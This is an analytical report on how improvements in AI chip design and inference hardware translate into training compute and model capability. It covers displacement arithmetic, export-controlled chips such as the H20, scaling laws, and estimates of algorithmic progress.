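Designers can ease memory limits, but usually by changing the chip's architecture. They can keep data close to the circuits that need it, as OpenAI did, or use number formats with fewer bits. Groq's inference chips use only memory built into the chip, with no high-bandwidth memory, so a large model needs a great many chips. A placement tool that receives a finished netlist can't make any of these changes.

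### From tape-out to a working fleet

After tape-out, the factory makes masks, which are stencils for printing the circuit onto wafers, and uses them to produce a small first batch of chips. Engineers test these chips and correct what they can. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from writing the chip's logic to testing the first chips at about 18 months.

Volume production comes next. Epoch AI estimates that a chip uses up its share of a wafer about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and memory about 8 weeks before. Making one chip therefore takes months, but Wei put the time needed to build up to large numbers at one to two years after a customer approves the product. The owner also has to install the chips in servers, connect them and adapt its software. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips by late October 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the company had not recorded any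 Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

A design tool mostly shortens the work before tape-out, so the dilution formula also applies to calendar time. If a chip takes 36 months from first plans to volume production, and 12 of those months are design work that AI can speed up, halving that design time saves 6 months, or a sixth of the total.

New chips join a fleet of old ones, and how much the old chips dilute the gain depends on how fast the fleet is growing. Epoch AI finds that new capacity doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth per year. If that continues and nobody retires a chip, chips bought in the past year will always make up 60% of the world's capacity.

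The table below shows how much a design improvement that adds 10% to each new chip's output would add to the world's total computing capacity. It assumes, unrealistically, that every AI chip sold has the improvement.

| Time since the first sale | Only the first year's chips have the improvement | All later chips have it too | All later chips have it, but the fleet grows only 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
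| 1 year | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 years | 2.4% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 3 years | 1.0% | 9.4% | 5.4% |

When computing capacity grows rapidly, old chips soon become a small share of the total, but so do chips with an improvement that designers fail to carry into the next generation. If growth slows, old chips limit the gain for much longer. A real improvement would reach only one company's chips, so its effect on world capacity would be smaller throughout.

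Buyers switch to new chips faster than owners retire old ones. By January 2026, Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300 and less than 10% from the H100, released in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI found that leading chips stay in use for training the largest models for a median of 3.9 years, measured from a chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. Owners who are short of power have a reason to retire chips sooner, since Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100.

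### Design and the other sources of hardware progress

The world's AI compute grows because companies buy more chips and because the chips get better. Epoch AI finds that raw performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that trend still holds, the 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity implies that the number of chips grows about 1.56-fold a year, so quantity and quality contribute roughly equally. The split can be quite different in a single quarter. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the computing power it shipped doubled, which implies that the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

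Epoch AI attributes the recent improvement in chips to better architectures, denser transistors and number formats with fewer bits, but does not say how much each contributed. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so the move from 32 bits to 8 or 4 increased throughput by a factor of roughly four to eight. That gain was not immediate, because in past cycles developers took three to four years to widely adopt a new format, according to Epoch AI. The formats cannot get much smaller.

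Manufacturing still brings regular gains. TSMC says its A14 process, due in volume production in 2028, will use 25% to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed, or run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. The wire saving in Illustration A is about a thirtieth of that power reduction. AI's gains compare better on chip area. A13, a refinement of A14, will shrink a whole chip by a little over 6%, and OpenAI credited AI with making Jalapeño's matrix engine 10% smaller. If the engine took up 60% of the chip, the two savings would be about equal.

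Epoch AI says that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, but also that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. Even at the slower rate, the industry matches Illustration A's 0.9% gain in about two weeks.

Architecture is the part of chip design most likely to account for a large share of progress. *Defying Moore* calculates that moving from a 7-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process speeds up language models by at most 1.45 times. It also models Galileo, an AI chip designed for the older 12-nanometre process, and finds that the chip could outperform both Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and its 5-nanometre H100. If this is right, a good architecture can make up for several generations of manufacturing. However, Galileo's results come from models and simulation, while Nvidia's chips are real products that also have to run many other kinds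 of program.

Design therefore accounts for much of hardware progress if it includes architecture, but very little if it means layout alone. Narrow tools have mostly worked on layout so far.

Finishing chips sooner may help more than improving their layout. At 1.6-fold a year, performance per chip rises by about 12% in three months, so a company that finishes each chip three months sooner would always have chips about 12% better than otherwise. That advantage would stay constant. To speed up progress, AI tools would have to keep shortening the time between generations without shrinking the improvement in each one. That might be possible for architecture, but new manufacturing processes arrive on TSMC's schedule, and Wei says that developing one, building the factories and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years.

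## Can computing gained in one use be moved to training general models?

The owner of a better chip can usually turn the gain into more training, even if the chip itself is unsuitable for training. There are four ways to do it:

1. Reassignment. The owner gives the same chip a different job.
2. Displacement. A specialised chip takes over one job and frees general chips, or the power they used, for training.
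3. Money. A cheaper way of serving customers leaves money to buy or rent more chips.
4. Inference for training. Developers run models at scale to produce material that models then learn from, so a better inference chip contributes to training without doing any itself.

### Reassigning the same chip

A GPU can serve customers during the day and train a model at night. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

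A developer can only reassign chips that it controls. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and cloud companies also run the two developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says a developer may be unable to switch the capacity serving those cloud customers to research. It estimates this capacity at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and at most about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, so both developers could still reassign most of the compute behind their models.

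Chips can also move between businesses. Google and Meta use AI chips both to recommend advertisements and in their AI laboratories, so a more efficient advertising system could free capacity for the laboratories. SpaceX rents chips to a competitor. In the stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes, the company says it is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

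### How developers divide their compute

Displacement can free only the compute a developer now uses to serve customers, and that share varies a good deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion. Epoch AI puts the company's inference spending that year at $1.8 billion. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

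For Anthropic's 2025 figures, Epoch AI used press reports of training costs, revenue and profit margins. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing, as described by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
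| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

OpenAI's serving share roughly doubled in a year, while Anthropic's appears to have fallen as its revenue grew very fast, although a press estimate and a company filing may not count the same costs. A smaller share for research and training can still be a larger amount. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and half of that would be about $8 billion for research and training, 60% more than the year before.

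Only a small part of that money pays for the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and training compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. They find 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending.

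### A worked example of displacement

Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts of power and uses 50 for inference and 50 for research and training. It then moves all its inference to chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt, the low end of what OpenAI reported for Jalapeño. Serving the same customers now takes 50/1.5, or 33.3 megawatts. That leaves 66.7 megawatts for research and training, a gain of a third.

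If i is the share of power that inference used at first, and r is how many times more work per watt the new chips do, then:

gain for research and training = i(1 − 1/r) / (1 − i)

The gain is larger for a developer that uses more of its power for inference. If inference took only 26% of the power, as it took 26% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, the same chips would add about 12% to the power available for research and training, instead of 33%. When inference takes half the power, even an inference chip that used no power could only double the amount left for research and training.

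Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had the computing capacity of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Freeing a sixth of that would release the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s, or three-quarters of OpenAI's fleet a year earlier. But OpenAI's power capacity had been tripling every year, and at that pace a fleet grows by a third in about three months, so replacing every inference chip would have been worth roughly three months' growth.

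The result also depends on power being limited. In the example, the developer had 50 megawatts' worth of GPUs doing inference. It can switch 16.7 megawatts' worth to training, but has to turn off, sell or move the rest to free up power for the new chips. A developer with enough spare power could switch all of them to training, which would double its training compute.

If the number of chips is the limit, switching inference to specialised chips can leave less computing for training. A Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work per watt as a GB300 but has half the power rating, so it does about 25% less work per chip. Replacing 50 GB300s on inference would take 67 Jalapeños. A developer limited to 100 chips in total would then have 33 left for training instead of 50. Displacement works better if the specialised chips add to the GPUs a company could buy anyway, for example because a different supplier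 has reserved the factory capacity.

The effect on training also depends on how the developer divides the extra power. If it spreads 16.7 megawatts evenly over its research, the power for each research use grows by a third. If final training runs use 5 of the original 50 megawatts and get the whole gain, their power grows more than fourfold. Few developers would go that far, because larger runs usually need more preparatory experiments, but a developer can still turn a modest gain across the fleet into a large one for a single model.

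### When demand absorbs the gain

So far the developer has served the same amount of inference as before. In the table below, demand grows while power stays at 100 megawatts, on the assumption that the developer serves every customer before using any computing for training.

| Demand for inference | Left for research and training with the old chips | Left with the new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 MW | 66.7 MW |
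| 25% higher | 37.5 MW | 58.3 MW |
| 50% higher | 25 MW | 50 MW |
| Doubled | None | 33.3 MW |

Once demand for inference has grown by 50%, research and training have no more computing than they started with. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue is only a rough guide to how much inference a company runs, but growth near this rate would use up the gain within months if the fleet did not grow too.

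Whether the gain has really disappeared depends on why demand grew. If demand would have grown anyway, the new chips leave research with 50 megawatts instead of the 25 the old ones would have left, so the benefit to training has increased. If demand grew because inference became cheaper, the gain has gone to customers. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects this to happen, saying cheaper AI would let a company review every contract or prepare a tailored analysis for every customer.

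A developer may also have been turning customers away to protect its research. It could then use all of the new capacity to serve those customers, leaving training with the same 50 megawatts. This seems quite realistic for 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Anthropic's figures are the best reason to doubt that customers will use all the computing. Less than a third of its computing went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, though it could presumably have sold more. Management decides how much to keep for research, and a developer that expects to be judged on its next model has good reason to keep a lot.

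### Turning savings into chips

Serving customers also earns money for training, as in OpenAI's flywheel. The new chip leaves more of that money for training only if it lowers the cost of inference, and using less power may not lower that cost much. Jalapeño, for instance, produces only about as much output per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin, so a company would save little money by choosing one over the other.

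Buying compute with the savings can also be difficult. Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was due mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which the company said "costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half of that spending was at the higher price. According to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026), Google said in November that customers had already claimed every TPU it had.

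Still, developers can bid for a large pool of compute. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. A developer with enough money can outbid other users for the rest. In the short term, this moves existing chips to general models without adding to the world's supply, but it can be much faster than building new factories.

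### Inference that feeds training

The boundary between inference and training is least clear in reinforcement learning. When a developer trains a language model this way, the model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks, using ordinary inference. Only the later adjustment of its weights (the internal numbers that training changes) needs a chip that supports training.

Synthetic data works in a similar way. A developer runs one model to write text, solutions or conversations, and trains another model on the results. The inference can happen months before the training and in a different data centre.

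There is no good public figure for how much compute goes into synthetic data or into attempts during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu list synthetic data among the items that make up most research spending, but they don't separate it from experiments. Reinforcement learning attempts are even harder to count because they occur in both experiments and final runs.

Denain and Wu's assumptions suggest there is something to gain. To convert calculation into cost, they assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak arithmetic speed in ordinary training. They assume a lower range for reinforcement learning because it is "inference-heavy" and inference uses the chips less fully. They give this range as 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so the numbers are rough. But in either range the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time, and a chip such as Jalapeño can reduce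 that idle time.

The dilution formula shows how much a faster inference chip would speed up reinforcement learning. If producing attempts takes 70% of the time in a reinforcement-learning run, and an inference chip does this 1.5 times as fast, the run takes 0.7 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 23%, less time. The developer could then do about 30% more reinforcement learning in the same time without improving its training chips. The 70% is an assumption, but the gain would still be substantial at half that share.

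Growth in customer demand also limits this route less than it limits displacement. A developer that is using every spare GPU to serve customers can still generate attempts on inference chips during quiet hours, then use its remaining training chips to train models on those attempts.

### Chips that cannot train

Most owners of specialised chips also own or rent general ones. OpenAI did not design its Jalapeño chip for training, and says it will continue to deploy chips from Nvidia and other partners widely for both training and inference. Google sells a TPU 8t for training and a TPU 8i for inference. In November 2026 it added two variants, due in 2027. The 8i Max joins two TPU chips to handle very long inputs, and the 8tx encrypts sensitive data on the chip. Both reconfigure existing silicon, so a chip can be specialised further without a completely new design.

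Specialised chips make displacement more effective but reassignment harder. A company with only GPUs can switch them to training at night, when customer demand is low. If it instead buys separate chips for training and inference, it has to choose the proportion of each when it orders them, and the inference chips may sit idle at night unless it can use them to generate synthetic data or reinforcement-learning attempts.

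Google is reportedly considering a much more specialized chip. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* describes Frozen v2, a design that would build the blueprint of the Gemini model into the hardware. Employees working on it have projected that it would generate 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's newest TPUs. They hope to start deploying it in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026).

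A model's architecture is the sequence of operations it performs with its weights. An ordinary chip reads both the architecture and the weights from memory. Frozen v2 would have part of the architecture etched into its circuits, so it should do fewer calculations and move less data. The Decoder reports that Google dropped an earlier design that also built the weights into the circuits, because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and become outdated too quickly. Frozen v2 could still load new weights. Google had not decided how much of the architecture to build into the circuits.

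The more of Gemini's architecture Google fixes in the chip, the less the chip can do. It might be unable to run a competitor's model or a later Gemini with a different structure. Because chips take years to reach volume production, Google would have to decide much of Gemini's 2028 architecture well in advance. The chip would probably also be useless for training, which involves running the model forwards to get an answer and then working backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. A circuit built only for the forward sequence cannot do the backward calculation.

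| Chip | What the design fixes | How it can help training |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Very little | Trains models itself |
| Jalapeño | An emphasis on inference, but not one model | Displacement; attempts and synthetic data from many models |
| Frozen v2 | Part of Gemini's architecture | Displacement; attempts and synthetic data from models with that architecture |
| Google's abandoned first Frozen design | Gemini's architecture and weights | Displacement; synthetic data from one version of Gemini |

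Frozen v2 could be used in reinforcement learning because the weights change after each round of attempts but the architecture stays the same. The abandoned design's weights would have been out of date after the first round, so it could not have been used this way.

Displacement does not require this flexibility, because a chip that could run only one popular model would still free general chips from running it. In the 100-megawatt example, a chip 6 times as efficient would cut the power for inference from 50 megawatts to 8.3 and raise the power left for research and training by 83%. A chip 10 times as efficient would raise it by 90%. Demand for inference would have to grow 6-fold in the first case, or 10-fold in the second, to absorb the whole gain.

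Those numbers apply only if one etched design takes over all of Google's inference, which is unlikely for a company with many models. If it took over half, the gain would be 42% for a chip 6 times as efficient and 45% for one 10 times as efficient. At that point the gain depends mainly on how much of the work the chip can do, and making it more efficient would add very little. An inflexible chip therefore has to be much more efficient than a flexible one to free as much compute. It would also be a poor purchase if researchers found a better architecture soon after tape-out.

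### Software, memory and networks

Moving a chip to a new job may take a lot of work, even if the chip is flexible enough to do it. Engineers have to write new kernels and model-specific optimisations for each model family on Jalapeño. With AI writing much of the code, OpenAI's team brought three models outside its original plans to high performance within two months. That delay is short for a chip that will serve customers for years, but too long for a researcher who wants to try something different next week.

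Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome when training on inference chips. A chip running a finished model must store the model's weights and some working data. During training, it must also store the proposed changes to the weights, running averages of earlier changes and usually a more precise copy of the weights. A common training setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for a model compressed to 4 bits per weight for inference. Kimi K2.5, the largest publicly available model that OpenAI tested on Jalapeño, has about a trillion weights. It would need roughly 500 gigabytes to run at 4 bits per weight and 16,000 gigabytes to train, not counting working data.

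A large training run also needs fast connections between all its chips, because they must repeatedly combine their results. Inference is easier to divide, since one group of chips can answer a user without exchanging data with other groups. Nvidia's H800, another chip it made for China, has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume that developers get less of that speed from the H800 in practice.

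These obstacles apply mainly to training on chips built for inference. With displacement, the chips that move to training are GPUs that were already suitable for it, so the owner only has to get the inference software working on the new chip. Location may still limit their use, because a few thousand GPUs scattered across several cities are better suited to experiments and reinforcement-learning attempts than to one large training run.

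### The H20 as a test of "inference only"

Nvidia's H20 offers some evidence of what happens when a country can buy chips that are good at inference but poor at training. Nvidia made it for China by reconfiguring the H100 after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, put the H20's computing throughput at 14% of the H100's. But Nvidia kept the memory fast, so the H20 remained good at decode.

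The United States stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, as Lim reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (2025), and reversed the decision three months later. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing then issued official notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia stopped production, leaving about 700,000 chips intended for China idle, according to The Decoder.

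In January 2026 the US government eased its rules for the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and suitable for training as well as inference, but the Chinese government held back most of the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre chips of the Hopper generation to China. That generation includes the H20, so Chinese companies can still use the H20s they have but can no longer expect new ones from Nvidia.

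The H20 can be used to train a model. It has 14% of the H100's throughput, so a developer would need about seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, plus the electricity and connections for all seven. This makes a large training run expensive and slow, but not impossible. Windsor similarly doubted that the 2025 ban would stop China from producing language models, because chips mostly determine how quickly and cheaply a company can do so.

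Buying inference chips can also free better chips for training. Suppose a Chinese company has 1,000 H800s and uses half for training and half to serve customers. If it buys enough H20s to take over the customer work, and has power for both, it can double the number of H800s it uses for training. The H20s can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on decode. So selling a country only "inference only" chips limits its training much less than the chips' arithmetic speed suggests, as long as it has some better chips it can move to training.

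How much of this happened is hard to establish, because Chinese developers don't publish full accounts of which chips they used for which work. Their results show that they can still train strong models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best model with downloadable weights on its index of cyber capabilities, scoring at the level of the leading closed models six to seven months earlier. Without better records, not much of that result can be attributed to the H20, since developers in China have also had access to H800s, Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad. Those other sources would also make displacement possible.

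## How much general capability does extra computing buy?

Extra computing makes a language model better at predicting text. Developers can forecast the size of that improvement fairly well, but they find it much harder to forecast what the model will then be able to do. Their effective compute grows so fast that a one-off gain from a better chip soon becomes small by comparison. At recent rates, 10% more compute equals about two weeks of progress.

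### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, largely by reinforcement learning. The best-known scaling laws describe pretraining.

Developers use these laws to forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a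 90% chance would have a loss of 0.11.

Loss falls as a power of compute:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. E is the floor on the loss, which no amount of compute can remove because nothing can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above that floor by the same percentage.

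*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the floor at 1.9 and α at 0.093 for the small models trained in the study. The table applies these numbers to a hypothetical model with a loss of 3.9.

| Compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| 10% more | 1.98 | 3.88 |
| A third more | 1.95 | 3.85 |
| 10 times | 1.61 | 3.51 |
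| 100 times | 1.30 | 3.20 |

With 10% more compute, the loss above the floor falls by only 0.9%. Gundlach and colleagues mention that another group, which used different text and tokenized it differently, estimated α at 0.154. That would make the reduction 1.5%.

Real training runs follow the formula only approximately. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI coding company Magic, gives results for four models the company trained with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Their losses on private code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that can be compared across models with different tokens. The first two increases in compute lowered the loss by 0.024 and 0.020. On that pattern, the third should have lowered it by about 0.017, but the loss fell by only 0.008. The last run may have used somewhat less than ten times the compute of the one before, since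 Magic says it cost about $4 million, compared with about $0.5 million for the earlier run.

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and the usual advice since 2022 has been to increase the number of weights and tokens at the same rate. A developer with 10% more compute would therefore train a model with about 5% more weights and need about 5% more text to train it.

### From loss to capability

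OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks loss is a good guide to what AI can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other AI methods use intelligence that pretraining has already produced. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

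A drop in loss of about a sixth separates GPT-4 from a model that can do original mathematics. But Pachocki could match these losses to capabilities only after testing the models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer can estimate how far 10% more compute will lower a model's loss without knowing whether the model will be able to do anything new.

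Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ greatly in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped discover the scaling laws for language models, so he has no obvious reason to play down pretraining.

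### Final runs, experiments and inference

A scaling law gives the benefit of extra compute in a final pretraining run. Developers use most of their research compute for other things, where the benefit is harder to calculate.

Experiments help developers find better algorithms, but many have to be large because results from small models can mislead. Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can also overlook a method because its advantage becomes large only at large scale. More compute for experiments reduces both risks, but nobody has published a formula for how many discoveries it yields.

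Inference compute makes a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on a problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional models to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost much more to run, so a better inference chip is especially useful for them. The chip also helps as soon as it is installed, without anyone training a new model.

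Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and increased inference compute. These changes came so close together that Epoch AI can't separate their effects. One of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained models for. Some of the acceleration on the other measures may also have come from giving models more attempts and more tools.

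Cheaper inference can change how developers pretrain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as would be ideal for models of that size. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run, even though a larger model trained on less text would have a lower loss for the same training compute. An efficient inference chip would let a developer choose a somewhat larger model and so get more capability from the same training chips.

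### Compute or better algorithms?

Developers can increase effective compute by using more chips or finding better algorithms. To compare the two, researchers estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method would need three times as much, the new one counts as a threefold gain in efficiency.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 230 historical models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Compute itself rose by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore contributed about 60% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms about 40%.

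Gundlach and colleagues looked for those 22,000-fold gains in experiments and found very little of them in small models. They removed modern features one at a time from a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a given loss. For most features, removal less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the features made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so estimates made this way can greatly overstate the total.

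The group then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. Other improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this total came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text.

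The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the 352 a lot. But the finding that small models gained much less than large ones is based on measurement, and it agrees with Magic's experience.

To measure more recent progress, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient.

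| Study | Period | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |

(The 2.8 comes from an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months. Growth of 22,000-fold over 11 years works out at 2.5-fold a year.)

These studies all leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning, where much of the recent progress has occurred. Patel and Han caution against concluding that recipes hardly matter. Many improvements in model design let developers train on far more chips without the process breaking down, but this benefit doesn't show up as higher efficiency in a small experiment. Without these improvements, an owner of more compute might be unable to use it.

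Leading developers may be improving their methods much faster than the public studies suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. He guesses that companies get this figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model, which includes some benefit from the new model's larger scale. In his invented example, the gain is about 3-fold measured this way and 2.5-fold if both years' methods use the same compute. The distortion is small because compute grows for only a year between the two models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across more than a decade of growth.

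### Converting a gain into time

If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, a one-off gain of m puts a developer ahead of its previous schedule by:

years gained = ln(m) / ln(r)

At r = 10, a 10% gain is worth 0.095/2.303 = 0.041 years, or 15 days. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by their own figure for algorithms gives r = 8.6, while the 2.83-fold figure from Ho and colleagues gives r = 11.6. If the rumours of tenfold algorithmic gains are true, r would be 41.

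The table uses three gains from the earlier examples: 0.9% from shorter wires, 10% from a better chip in part of a fleet, and one third from moving inference to new chips. It also includes a tenfold gain for comparison.

| Annual growth in effective compute | 0.9% gain | 10% gain | Gain of a third | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold (compute alone) | 2.3 days | 25 days | 74 days | 20 months |
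| 8.6-fold | 1.5 days | 16 days | 49 days | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 1.4 days | 15 days | 46 days | 12 months |
| 11.6-fold | 1.3 days | 14 days | 43 days | 11 months |
| 41-fold | 0.9 days | 9 days | 28 days | 7 months |

The conversion is not very sensitive to r, because it depends only on r's logarithm. Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters about as much. If all of them came from running known algorithms with more compute, a 10% chip gain would also raise algorithmic efficiency slightly. That raises ln(m) and ln(r) in the same proportion, so the algorithmic gains cancel out and the first row of the table applies. The 10% would then be worth 25 days instead of 16. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the 88%, the true value could be closer to 25 days, although someone still has to invent each algorithm before anyone can scale it up.

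The formula also assumes that the gain happens once and raises all of a developer's compute equally. A design tool that made each year's chips an extra 10% better, on top of the usual improvement, would raise r from 10 to 11, and the developer would gain another 15 days each year. A gain concentrated in final training runs is worth more time. At r = 10, the more than fourfold increase in compute for those runs in the 100-megawatt example is worth over seven months for the developer's models.

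Shortages of text, memory or staff could make any of these gains worth less. The estimates of r come from pretraining, so they may not apply to compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. The formula also can't predict what a developer will be able to do two weeks sooner.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

All the algorithmic estimates above except the rumours end in 2025 or earlier, and pretraining progress at OpenAI appears to have sped up since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 losses that Pachocki published. They found that the slope changed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's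 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Steady growth in effective compute should reduce loss more and more slowly as loss approaches its floor, so even a constant rate of decline would have been good progress. But the earlier rate of decline was unusually low. Don't Worry About the Vase reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If so, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

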